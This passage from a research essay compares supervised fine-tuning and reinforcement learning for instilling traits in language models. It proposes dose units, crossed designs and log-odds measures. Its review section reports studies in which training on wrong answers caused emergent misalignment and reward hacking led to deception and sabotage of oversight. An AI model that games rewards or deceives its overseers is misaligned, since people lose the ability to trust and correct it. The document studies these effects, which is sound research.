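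The KL values show that Self-SFT ended far from its target. The untrained Llama model answered about 41% of the knowledge questions correctly. Going by average rates, raising that to 50% requires a base-to-trained KL of only about 0.02 nats. Self-SFT produced 39.3 nats, so nearly all of the model's movement was unnecessary for the gain in accuracy.

Limited data could explain some of it. The lemma concerns the full distribution of successful responses, but Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per question and kept the correct ones, which at 41% accuracy leaves about two per question. If a question has 1,000 equally likely correct responses, imitating all of them wouldn't change the model's wording, but memorising two would add $\ln 500$, or 6.2 nats, of trained-to-base KL. The model wouldn't memorise everything in two passes through the data, but it would move towards accidental features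 of the sample. In Liang and colleagues' terms, those features are a style, even if the model that wrote the responses has no distinct style.

RL also samples only a few responses per question, but it discards them and samples again, so a phrase that happens to appear in one batch gets no lasting advantage. Chen and colleagues tested this with Iterative-SFT, which collects new responses from the current model at the start of each epoch. It matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. They conclude that the data must be at least approximately on-policy. However, new responses in each epoch also give the model more varied text, so the benefit might come from variety rather than from the data being on-policy.

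The learning rate is probably the larger factor. The small models' default is $10^{-4}$, and ordinary SFT caused severe forgetting at that rate in Joshi and colleagues' reruns. That rate may be especially harmful for Self-SFT because Adam rescales small gradients. A model already gives its own responses a fairly high probability, so the consistent part of the gradient is weak and much of the rest is noise from the sample. Adam's steps don't shrink to match, so some of the movement will be in random directions.

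Chen and colleagues tried Self-SFT at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. It forgot less, but it didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task even after ten epochs. The run may have been too short to count as evidence against the learning rate as an explanation. If they kept their usual batch size of 128, the number of steps times the learning rate was about a third of the value in Joshi and colleagues' gentle runs on Llama 3.2 1B, which used smaller batches and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Those runs forgot over 80% less than ordinary SFT and kept nearly all of its gain on the new task or increased it.

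An experiment could separate these explanations by running Self-SFT with fixed and with refreshed responses, each at harsh and gentle settings. Another run could use a larger fixed set with as many different responses as the refreshed set. If gentle settings alone remove the forgetting, the learning rate caused it. If the larger fixed set prevents forgetting as well as refreshed data does, variety matters more than recency. The laboratory in the invented example could run this on trait A, since its base model already asks for confirmation 30% of the time and could generate the demonstrations itself.

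## What has been found when both methods train dispositions rather than skills?

Most of the evidence on displacement and forgetting comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and science questions. A few studies have trained traits instead. The four below don't show which method instils a trait with less training, because each study either used only SFT or applied the two methods to different starting models or at different stages of training. They do suggest that RL depends more on the starting model than SFT does, and that later RL can weaken one trait while leaving another intact.

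### Bad advice, by SFT and by RL

Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code without warning the user. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues then produced it with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

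Training models to give wrong answers caused misalignment with both SFT and RL. For SFT, the researchers generated 6,000 user questions in each of several domains and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. For RL, they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, in four of the same domains (code, health, law and car maintenance), using a language model prompted to reward inaccurate answers as the grader. They tested all the models on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

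The SFT and RL experiments used the same domains and test, but they started from different models and set the amount of training differently. SFT used a fixed 6,000 demonstrations per domain. In RL, misalignment and the share of incoherent answers both kept rising as training went on, so Wang and colleagues used the latest checkpoint with under 5% incoherent answers (and under 15% by a looser definition). Runs that stayed coherent for longer therefore got more training, and a difference in misalignment between two RL domains could reflect the domain or the amount of training.

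The same problem affects the results Wang and colleagues got when they repeated the experiments with "helpful-only" versions of both models, which had not gone through safety training. Under SFT, these versions became about as misaligned as the ordinary ones, but under RL they became substantially more misaligned. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the starting model's behaviour matters more for on-policy methods.

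That would make sense, because RL can only reinforce what the model already writes. But the helpful-only models may also have stayed coherent for longer and so received more RL. Comparing the two versions of o3-mini after the same number of rollouts would test this explanation. And since SFT and RL were applied to different models, the contrast might come from how OpenAI trained GPT-4o and o3-mini rather than from the difference between SFT and RL.

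Wang and colleagues also note that RL provides little information, since a reward is a single number. They conclude that if rewards alone can make a model broadly misaligned, that behaviour must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This fits the earlier point that bits don't measure dose well, since a few bits can be enough to select a behaviour that affects nearly everything the model writes.

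Later results on RL are mixed, and they mostly concern reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task. Wang and colleagues had already found that reward hacking on real coding tasks caused more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used RL to teach reward hacking to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Severe emergent misalignment stayed at or below 0.5% after every training run. But in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported emergent misalignment from reward hacking in RL environments used for real products. The studies used different models and environments, and possibly different amounts of RL. Without a unit for the amount of training, nobody can rule out that the gpt-oss-20b runs were too short.

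### Changing only who wrote the answers

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Conditional misalignment*, but without RL. They trained GPT-4.1 to give confident, obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself in one condition, and Qwen3-32B had written them in the other. Both conditions used the same 6,000 questions and the same system prompt in training, which told the model to answer trivia wrongly and handle everything else truthfully.

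They then asked the trained models open questions unrelated to trivia. With the training prompt, about 11.7% of answers were misaligned after training on GPT-4.1's own text and about 21.8% after training on Qwen's. With a similar harmless prompt, or one that asked for correct answers, the model trained on its own text gave no misaligned answers.

This comparison isolates the effect of the demonstrations' source. Both conditions were SFT on a fixed dataset, so even the one that Dubiński and colleagues call on-policy had no rewards, penalties for failures or fresh samples as the model changed. The result therefore supports the idea that unfamiliar text causes more side effects, but it doesn't show whether RL would have caused fewer.

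Even here, equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal amounts of training. A model assigns higher probability to its own answers than to another model's, so Qwen's answers probably carried more bits and produced a larger loss. Dubiński and colleagues worried that GPT-4.1's own answers would hardly change it, so they discarded every answer, from either model, that contained a word beginning with "a". By the filtering lemma, if half of GPT-4.1's answers to a question passed the filters, the distribution of the remaining answers would be only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the original.

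Further tests on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B used training text at five levels of unfamiliarity, and misalignment rose with the text's surprisal. The gap between 11.7% and 21.8% could therefore come from who wrote the answers or from a larger amount of training, measured in bits. However, in a version of the two-author experiment with the same two models, self-written answers substantially reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

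### A character trained in stages

Khursheed and colleagues used SFT and RL one after the other to teach gpt-oss-20b a "constitution", a short document describing how the model should behave. Its five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, and favour America. The last two are useful for measurement because the original model rarely showed either preference.

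Training had three stages.

1. The model trained on 25 million tokens of synthetic documents describing a model that follows the constitution.
2. SFT used 5,104 question–answer pairs, of which 2,052 concerned the constitution and the rest mathematics and programming. gpt-oss-20b had written the answers itself with the constitution in its prompt, and the prompt was then removed for training.
3. RL ran for 60 GRPO steps. A Claude model read each answer and gave a reward of 1 if it broke no rule and helped the user. Mathematics and programming answers also had to be correct.

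The table compares the doses in the last two stages. It assumes one pass through the SFT data and one update per RL step. It also uses the highest SFT learning rate, although the rate fell during training.

| Unit | SFT | RL | RL relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 5,104 | 55,680 | 10.9 |
| Responses to constitution questions | 2,052 | 15,360 | 7.5 |
| Gradient steps | 319 | 60 | 0.19 |
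| Steps × learning rate | 0.032 | 0.0018 | 0.06 |

Depending on the unit, RL therefore involved either 11 times as much training as SFT or about a seventeenth as much. The spread is the same as in the invented example, but these figures come from a real attempt to train traits.

After all three stages, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. It is unclear how much RL contributed, because the documents and SFT had already changed the model before RL began. gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8.1% of 313 harmful requests in disguised wording. The figure was at most 1.4% both after SFT and after RL. RL had almost nothing left to improve, so the lack of further change doesn't show that it is worse than SFT at teaching this rule.

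Honesty, by contrast, got worse during RL. On MASK, a test of whether models state things they believe to be false, lying fell after training on the documents and SFT, then returned close to its original rate after RL, even though the RL judge was checking for honesty along with the other rules. This may be because the RL questions rarely put the model under the kind of pressure that MASK applies, but the experiment doesn't test this.

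### What later training did to the character

Further RL affected the two preferences differently. After a control run of RL on harmless prompts, the models still chose the listed cheeses 90.0% to 99.7% of the time, but they chose the American company 18.8% to 89.0% of the time. In the runs that still rewarded the constitution on some prompts, they chose the American company at most 52.3% of the time. After RL on fixing software bugs, which is unrelated to either preference, one model chose the American company 59.5% of the time and another 77.0%.

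The same runs instilled both preferences, so the method and the overall training were identical. This makes the contrast better evidence of a difference between traits than most comparisons across methods. The comparison still isn't matched, because the published totals cover all five rules together and the model may have seen more questions about one preference than the other. The tests also differ, because the constitution names all 12 cheeses in the test but doesn't list the companies. The model can therefore remember the cheese preference as a list, but it has to apply the company preference to new cases.

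Results also varied a lot between individual runs. After RL in coding environments that rewarded cheating, one model chose the listed cheese in 359 of 360 tests. Another model, with the same character training and the same kind of RL, chose it only 46.4% of the time. A researcher who had only one of these runs could have concluded that the preference was either very durable or quite fragile, depending on the run.

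The wider literature on durability is also divided. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jagadeesh and colleagues in which RL towards beneficial traits made models more resistant to later harmful fine-tuning than a baseline given the same compute. They also cite work in which a small amount of conflicting data erased what earlier alignment training had taught.

### Two traits, two methods, one model

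Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report the closest case to the invented example in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They used SFT to make models reason in Greek when the question was in Greek, then used RL to make one of them obey an instruction to reason in English instead.

Before training, the model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reasoned in Greek on none of 5,156 Greek questions. SFT used a corpus of 118,092 rows, about half with written-out reasoning. The final version of the corpus paired Greek problems with their English originals so that the model would learn to match the language of the question. RL used 2,000 prompts, 400 of which included an instruction about which language to use, with 8 rollouts per prompt. Each RL run took about 78 GPU-hours.

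Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran RL four times with the same prompts, random seed and number of steps, changing only the reward. A program, rather than a judge, computed every reward.

| | Reasons in Greek on Greek questions | Obeys "reason in English" on Greek questions | Omits the requested answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 0% | 100% | 0.2% to 3.3%, by subject |
| After SFT | 98.0% | 44.8% | 24.1% |
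| After RL with random rewards | 98.1% | 44.1% | 22.1% |
| After RL for correct, complete and well-formatted answers | 98.2% | 48.8% | 2.5% |
| Same, plus a reward for matching the language | 98.0% | 45.9% | 5.6% |
| Same, plus a reward for obeying the instruction | 98.3% | 53.9% | 2.8% |

Whether the Greek habit or obedience looks easier to instil depends on which responses are counted. SFT raised the habit by 98 percentage points and RL raised obedience by 9, but the gains per thousand responses were much closer, at 0.8 points for SFT rows and 0.6 for rollouts. Only a fifth of the rollouts involved an instruction about language, and counting just those raises the RL figure to 2.8, which makes obedience look easier. Counting only the SFT rows with reasoning raises the SFT figure to 1.7. Obedience still looks easier, but slightly different numbers could easily have reversed the order again.

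The two traits also interfere with each other. The original model's 100% obedience means little, because it never reasoned in Greek even when told to. But SFT on Greek reasoning alone reduced obedience to zero, and pairing the languages brought it back to 44.8%, so RL was partly repairing damage from SFT. RL also began at an obedience rate where yes-or-no rewards carry the most information, whereas RL for the Greek habit would have had almost nothing to reward at first. If the measured rates are close to the rates under random sampling, the KL floor is about 0.02 nats for obedience and over 7 nats for the Greek habit.

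Comparing the four RL runs with each other is more informative than comparing the two methods, because the RL runs used the same amount of training. Random rewards changed almost nothing, so sampling and updating alone didn't produce the gain. Rewards that didn't depend on obedience still raised it by 4 points, so the obedience reward itself accounts for about 5 points of the 9-point gain. That is only a little more than twice the sampling error on 1,000 questions, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran each version once. Before training, they had decided to call the trait trainable only if obedience rose by at least 15 points and reached 60%. Obedience did neither, so they claim only that the trait responds to reward.

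### A trait that both methods trained

The last column of the table shows a second case. After SFT, the model often failed to write its answer on the line the prompt asked for. RL reduced the rate of this fault from 24.1% to 2.5%. In gpt-oss-20b, where the same fault affected 70% of answers, Kirouane and Petrocheilos instead added 2% more rows to the SFT data to demonstrate the right format, and the rate fell to 26%.

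Which method seems to have reduced the fault more depends on the measure. SFT reduced it by 44 percentage points and RL by 22, but RL cut the odds of the fault by a factor of 12 and SFT by a factor of 6.6. The models, starting rates and amounts of training all differed, so neither measure settles which method teaches the format better. Both methods produced a large change, though, so either can clearly train this trait.

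### Do traits survive RL because RL moves models less?

The Greek habit survived RL completely, even in the run with no reward for keeping it. This may not show that RL causes less forgetting of traits as well as skills, because so little RL might have left the habit intact whatever the source of the data. The RL learning rate was $10^{-6}$, compared with $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for SFT. Even if every RL prompt had its own gradient step, the product of steps and learning rate would be well over 100 times smaller than for SFT on the main corpus.

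The number of rollouts doesn't predict whether a trait survives either. Khursheed and colleagues' RL for cheating on code used 16,000 rollouts (50 steps of 40 tasks, with 8 attempts each), and Kirouane and Petrocheilos also used 16,000. One set left the Greek habit at 98%, while the other reduced a cheese preference to 46% in one run and barely changed it in another. An attempt at a coding task could include up to 32 tool uses, so the runs used very different numbers of tokens.

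### Low base rates and the opinion of a judge

None of these studies compares how far SFT and RL moved the same model when both reached the same rate of a trait. Whether RL also moves a model less when training traits can only be inferred from how the methods work, and there are reasons to expect its advantage to be smaller or less reliable than for skills.

In both the constitution and the Greek experiments, RL started from a model that SFT had already changed, so KL measured from that point can look small. RL can start without SFT if the model already shows a trait occasionally, but it then learns from few examples. For trait B, the first steps would push the model towards the wording of about four successful responses, much like SFT on four demonstrations. Later batches contain more varied successes, which should partly correct this bias towards their wording.

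A judge's mistakes also matter more when the trait is rare. Suppose the judge always recognises the trait but wrongly sees it in 2% of other responses. In the first batch for trait B, it would reward about four responses that show the trait and eight that don't, so two-thirds of the rewards would be wrong. For trait A, which starts at 30%, under 5% of rewards would be wrong. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out, but if a particular phrase fools the judge, RL will teach the model to use it. A program that checks responses can be exploited too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested their reward with 28 deliberate attacks before training and found three ways to exploit the draft version, including fluent reasoning that contained no calculation.

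Even a judge that makes no mistakes about the trait may also reward other qualities. Suppose trait A's judge rewards a request for confirmation only if it is polite, and half of the base model's requests are. The share of rewarded responses falls from 30% to 15%, and the smallest KL from the base model needed to always earn the reward rises from 1.20 to 1.90 nats. The additional 0.69 nats come from politeness, which the laboratory didn't set out to train. RL would still find a model near the base model that earns the reward, but that model could be further away than one trained by SFT on a fair sample of all the requests for confirmation.

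SFT data can also be closer to on-policy for traits than it usually is for skills. Telling a model to solve a mathematics problem won't help if it lacks the ability, but most models can ask for confirmation or state their uncertainty when prompted to. The laboratory can collect those responses, remove the instruction and train on them, as Khursheed and colleagues did with the constitution. The demonstrations then show a rare trait in the model's own wording. If RL stays close to the base model because the wording is familiar, SFT on these demonstrations should keep much of the same advantage, even for a trait that starts at 1%.

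## How should two traits trained by different methods be compared?

The most reliable way to compare the traits is to train each one with both methods. They can then be compared within each method, using runs with equal numbers of examples, steps and tokens, without converting an amount of SFT into an equivalent amount of RL. Measuring the behaviour throughout training also shows how many examples, steps and tokens each run had used when the behaviour reached the same frequency.

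### Train both traits both ways

In the invented example, the laboratory trained trait A (asking before an irreversible action) with SFT and trait B (stating uncertainty) with RL. A crossed design adds the two missing runs, trait A with RL and trait B with SFT. Both SFT runs use the same recipe, with the same number of demonstrations from the same source. Both RL runs also use the same recipe, with the same numbers of prompts and rollouts and equally reliable graders.

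Suppose that switching from trait A to trait B changes the gain by $t$ under SFT, and that switching from SFT to RL changes it by $m$ for trait A. If trait and method act independently, making both switches changes the gain by $t + m$. Any departure from that sum is an interaction, $i$. The two original runs therefore give one equation with three unknowns:

$$\text{gain}(B, RL) - \text{gain}(A, SFT) = t + m + i$$

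The table below uses invented numbers to show three situations that fit the original runs equally well. It gives gains in log-odds, a scale explained later. Trait A gained 3.0 on this scale and trait B gained 6.8.

| What is really going on | A by SFT (observed) | A by RL | B by SFT | B by RL (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trait matters | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Only the method or its dose matters | 3.0 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
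| Trait and method interact | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.8 |

In the last row, trait A gains more under SFT and trait B gains more under RL, so which trait is easier to train depends on the method.

An interaction could arise just because one trait starts out rarer. Consider a model with two possible responses, trained by very small steps of plain gradient descent. If the trait's current rate is $p$, an SFT step raises its log-odds in proportion to $1-p$. An average REINFORCE step is $p$ times as long, so it raises them in proportion to $p(1-p)$. Adding up the steps needed to reach 90% gives these totals, relative to trait A under SFT:

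| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Trait A, from 30% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Trait B, from 1% | 1.4 | 10.5 |

Trait B needs 1.4 times as many steps as trait A under SFT and about 7 times as many under RL, although they differ only in their starting rate. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would reduce the factor of 7 to about 3.5 if the groups were large, and Adam would change it again.

### Compare runs at the same rate

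The laboratory should save perhaps 20 checkpoints from each run and measure the trait's rate at each one, using the same test prompts and sampling settings. It can then find how many examples, tokens and operations the run had used when the rate passed 30%, 50% and 90%, and how far the model had moved from its starting point. Pharmacologists compare drugs similarly, by the dose that produces half the maximum effect.

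This response-matched comparison also helps correct for the traits' different starting rates. If the laboratory starts counting when each trait reaches 30%, both traits have to rise from 30% to 90%. The correction is imperfect because training has already changed trait B's model by then, while trait A's is still the base model.

Equal starting rates don't guarantee equal progress. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes two checkpoints of one model that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same RL with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Calling one trait "easier" to train than another should mean that it improves more from the same starting rate under the same recipe.

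Learning-rate schedules can distort comparisons made partway through training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers by the number of tokens each needed to reach a given loss. It found that an optimizer that led at an intermediate checkpoint could fall behind by the end of training as the learning rate decayed.

Their experiments concerned initial training, but the same problem could affect comparisons of SFT and RL. In Joshi and colleagues' reruns, for example, the SFT learning rate decayed while GRPO's stayed constant. Halfway through, the SFT run would still be taking large steps, so a checkpoint saved then might look worse than the final model from a run planned to end at that point. The laboratory can avoid this by keeping the learning rate constant for both methods, or by training separate runs of several planned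 lengths.

### Percentage points or log-odds?

A rise from 1% to 10% and a rise from 50% to 59% are both 9 percentage points, but the first makes the behaviour ten times as common and the second barely changes it. Log-odds capture the difference. The odds of a behaviour are its rate divided by the rate of its absence, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

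| Change in rate | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 9 | 2.40 |
| 50% to 59% | 9 | 0.36 |
| Trait A, 30% to 90% | 60 | 3.04 |
| Trait B, 1% to 90% | 89 | 6.79 |

Theory also supports using log-odds for RL. Suppose the reward is 1 when the model shows the trait and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The optimal policy then multiplies the starting odds of the trait by $e^{1/\beta}$. This adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds whatever the starting rate, so the same reward and penalty produce the same gain for every trait. Real training only approximates this solution, and raising the log-odds by one unit may take more training for one trait than for another.

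The measurement scale can change the conclusion of a crossed experiment, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* illustrates. Its random-reward experiment crossed an earlier and a later checkpoint with stored rollouts from each. The log-odds below are calculated from the average accuracies before and after training.

| Rollouts written by | Checkpoint trained | Start | Average gain, points | Gain in log-odds |
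|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 0.34 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 0.80 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 0.87 |

The later checkpoint's average lead is 3.9 percentage points with one set of rollouts and 10.8 with the other, which looks like a strong interaction. In log-odds, the leads are 0.12 and 0.07, so both are small and the interaction almost vanishes. But with the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, the best of 16 runs ended at 80% for the later checkpoint and 9.5% for the earlier one, which is a large difference on either scale.

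Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If SFT brings trait A to a higher final rate than RL does, but trait B to a lower one, the ranking of the two methods reverses between the traits whether rates are measured in percentage points or log-odds.

Log-odds are hard to measure precisely for rare traits. Seeing the behaviour once in 100 tests gives a standard error of about 1.0 in log-odds, compared with 0.22 for seeing it 30 times in 100. Trait B, at 1%, would need about 2,000 tests before training to match the precision that trait A, at 30%, gets from 100. Log-odds also become infinite at 0% and 100%, so 90% is a better target than 100%.

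### Change one thing at a time

The crossed design shows whether the method matters, but SFT and RL differ in several ways at once. Extra runs that each change one feature, called intermediate arms, can show which difference is responsible. The table lists these arms in order from ordinary SFT to RL, followed by a check on the result.

| From | To | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on another model's responses | SFT on the base model's own filtered responses | Who wrote the text |
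| SFT on the base model's own filtered responses | The same, with new responses each epoch | How recent the text is |
| SFT with new responses each epoch | RL | New responses every step, and failures count |
| RL | SFT on the RL model's outputs | Learning from rewards or copying the result |

All the arms should use the same prompts and grader.

The first contrast is harder to set up for a rare trait. Collecting 2,000 successful responses would take about 6,700 samples for trait A and 200,000 for trait B. The laboratory could instead instruct the model to show the trait, as Khursheed and colleagues did. It should do this for both traits, because an instruction also changes the model's wording.

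An experimental arm between these two could show whether a demonstration's content or its phrasing matters more. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) uses a sampling procedure to make outside demonstrations more like the model's own output, then runs ordinary SFT on them.

To separate the effect of variety from that of recency, the fixed dataset should be as large as all the refreshed run's data combined. The number of rounds also matters. Chen and colleagues trained on refreshed data for as many rounds as it took to match SFT's accuracy, but trained on fixed data for two epochs. This matches accuracy but leaves the amounts of training unequal.

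The step from refreshed SFT to RL can be divided further. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) starts from a minimal form of RL, with one rollout per prompt in each round and the raw reward in place of an advantage, and then examines what features such as advantages and extra rollouts add. With a 0-or-1 reward, the minimal version reinforces only newly sampled successful responses, so it differs from refreshed SFT mainly in how often the responses change. When advantages are added, failed responses also affect training.

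The laboratory could also vary the share of outside data between runs. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* proves that SFT on a mixture of the model's own successes and outside successes is equivalent to REINFORCE plus a reweighted contribution from the outside responses. Runs with 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% outside data would show whether side effects grow steadily or appear suddenly as that share increases.

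The last contrast tests whether the reward is still needed once the right text is available. If SFT on the RL model's outputs reaches the same rate with the same KL and forgetting, as it roughly did in Shenfeld and colleagues' forgetting experiment, RL's advantage lies in the responses it finds. The compute for this SFT run should include the RL run that produced the responses.

### Tune both methods by the same rule

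Using the same learning rate for both methods is often unfair, because the best setting for one may be poor for the other. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for both SFT and RL. When only 100 demonstrations were available, it also cut the SFT batch size from 64 to 2 so that SFT would take a similar number of steps. Joshi and colleagues, working on other tasks, selected SFT learning rates 7 to 17 times higher.

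Research on optimizers shows how much poor tuning can matter. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate of AdamW, the standard choice for language models, could make a widely used baseline up to twice as fast. Many papers had claimed that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights.

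The laboratory should therefore choose a selection rule before training, such as Joshi and colleagues' sum of gain and retention. They used one set of questions for selection and, where they had enough questions, another for the final scores. For traits, a suitable rule would be to take the settings that reach 90% on validation prompts and choose the one that loses the least earlier ability.

The comparison rule has to be set first because small changes to it can reverse the result. In Joshi and colleagues' science runs, SFT gained more than self-distillation (34.6 points versus 31.2) when forgetting was limited to 2 points, but slightly less (35.6 versus 36.0) when the limit was 3 points.

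Both methods also need the same number of tuning runs. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), a comparison of optimizers, gave every optimizer the same budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 runs. In language-model research, the budgets are often unequal. Joshi and colleagues tried twice as many settings for self-distillation as for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues' published ranges for the language tasks allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL, though they may not have run them all. If they did, the imbalance favoured SFT, so it can't explain why RL did better.

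Trying more settings raises the best score even if the settings are all equally good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 80 runs will beat the best of 10 by about 0.9 points on average. Rerunning each winning setting with new random seeds removes this advantage.

An equal search for each method could mean trying the same number of settings or using the same compute. In the invented example, one RL run uses as much compute as almost 11 SFT runs, so equal compute would leave RL with very few attempts. Trying equal numbers of settings is fairer for finding each method's best result, but it doesn't show how much compute the search takes. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) argues that the comparison should include the search, and plots how likely each optimizer is to be the best choice at each search budget. *How much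 progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) objects that random search can overstate the compute needed, because it runs every bad setting to the end. A practical answer is to try equal numbers of settings, stop hopeless runs by the same rule, and report the compute for the whole search.

The range of settings searched also needs checking. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tests whether its best runs tend to have a setting within 5% of the edge of the range, which would suggest that better settings lie outside it. Joshi and colleagues' batch sizes may have been too large, because five of the six settings they selected for their main 7-billion-weight model used a batch size of 16, the smallest they tried.

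The search needn't cover the whole grid. Joshi and colleagues describe a shortcut for SFT that starts with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate, then moves to a lower rate if earlier abilities drop by more than 2 points and to a higher one otherwise. When they applied it to their completed runs, it needed only 4 of the 21 settings. It found the best setting on two tasks, and on the third it chose one with a combined score 2.7 points below the best.

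Each method should use one setting that works well on average across both traits, because the doses within a method would no longer match if each trait had its own learning rate. Repeating the comparison with the best setting for each trait can serve as a second check.

Each condition needs several seeds, and RL may need more than SFT. When Joshi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge, SFT and GRPO both averaged about 72%. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for the gentler SFT setting and 3.9 for GRPO, so the average of three GRPO runs has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

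### Match the unit to the question

Once the runs have reached the same rate, the right measure depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Question | What to compare at the same rate |
|---|---|
| How much will training cost? | Compute or GPU-hours, including rollouts, graders and the making of demonstrations |
| How much human work does it take? | Demonstrations people write, reward labels they give, and time spent building the grader |
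| How much did the outputs change? | KL divergence from the base model, with the floor reported beside it |
| What were the side effects? | Forgetting, and changes in other traits |
| Which trait does the model learn more readily? | Training used by each trait under the same method and recipe |

Human work shows why the question has to come first. Suppose that writing a demonstration takes 5 minutes and grading a rollout takes 20 seconds. Writing trait A's 2,000 demonstrations would then take 167 hours, about the same as the 178 hours needed to grade trait B's 32,000 rollouts. If a language model graded the same 32,000 rollouts, people might only need to check 500 of its decisions, which would take less than 3 hours.

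### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the comparison in a different unit. That requires at least the following:

- the base model, each trait's starting and final rates, the number of tests behind them and the sampling settings
- the numbers of prompts, distinct responses and repeats, and who or what wrote the responses
- for RL, the group size, the reward rule, the grader's error rate and the share of groups with both successes and failures
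- gradient steps, batch size, optimizer, learning rate and its schedule, and the number format of the weights
- tokens generated and tokens trained on, with the formula used to turn them into compute
- KL in both directions, per response, with the prompts, temperature and estimator
- scores on earlier abilities, with written answers separate from multiple choice
- the trait's rate at every checkpoint, rather than only at the end
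- every setting tried, the selection rule, the cost of the search and the results for each seed

### When only two runs exist

Often the researcher has only the two original runs, but can still calculate the gain per unit of training in every unit and check whether the ranking stays the same. The table does this for the invented example, using the doses from the earlier conversion. A value above 1 means trait B gained more than trait A for the same amount of training.

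| Unit of training | B's gain per unit relative to A's, in points | The same in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| Prompt presentations | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Gradient steps | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Steps × learning rate | 23 | 35 |
| Responses in the loss | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Distinct responses | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Trained tokens | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Compute | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Trait B needed less training in four units and trait A needed less in the other four, so the runs don't show that either was easier to train. Switching to log-odds doesn't change any ranking here, but it would for a unit in which RL had used between 1.5 and 2.2 times as much as SFT. The laboratory can still report individual measurements, such as that trait B reached 90% with a quarter of the prompts and almost 11 times the compute.

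Training logs may allow a fairer comparison. RL logs record the average reward at every step, which tracks trait B's rate if the reward measures only the trait and the training prompts resemble the test prompts. Suppose the log shows that trait B passed 30% after 50 of its 80 steps. The remaining 30 steps raised trait B over the same range that trait A's whole run covered, so the choice between points and log-odds no longer matters. Those 30 RL steps took about a quarter as many gradient steps as trait A's run, three times as many responses and four times as much compute. The comparison still depends on the unit, but much less than before.

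The ranking by displacement may be more reliable. Suppose the laboratory measured the KL values from the earlier example, which leave 4.2 nats for trait A and 2.2 for trait B after subtracting the KL floor. It can test this result by varying the assumed starting rates. If trait B's true starting rate were 0.5% or 3%, its remainder would be 1.6 or 3.2 nats. Trait A's would stay between 3.9 and 4.4 nats for any starting rate from 21% to 40%. So the SFT run probably changed the outputs more than the trait required, although the cause could be the method, the learning rate or the source of the demonstrations.

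If the laboratory has the resources for only one more run, training trait B with SFT is the useful option that requires the least. It would take less than a tenth of the compute of an RL run, plus the work of producing 2,000 demonstrations. The laboratory could then compare the two traits under the same SFT recipe and, separately, compare the SFT and RL recipes on trait B. It would still need the fourth run to find out whether the difference between the traits is the same under RL.
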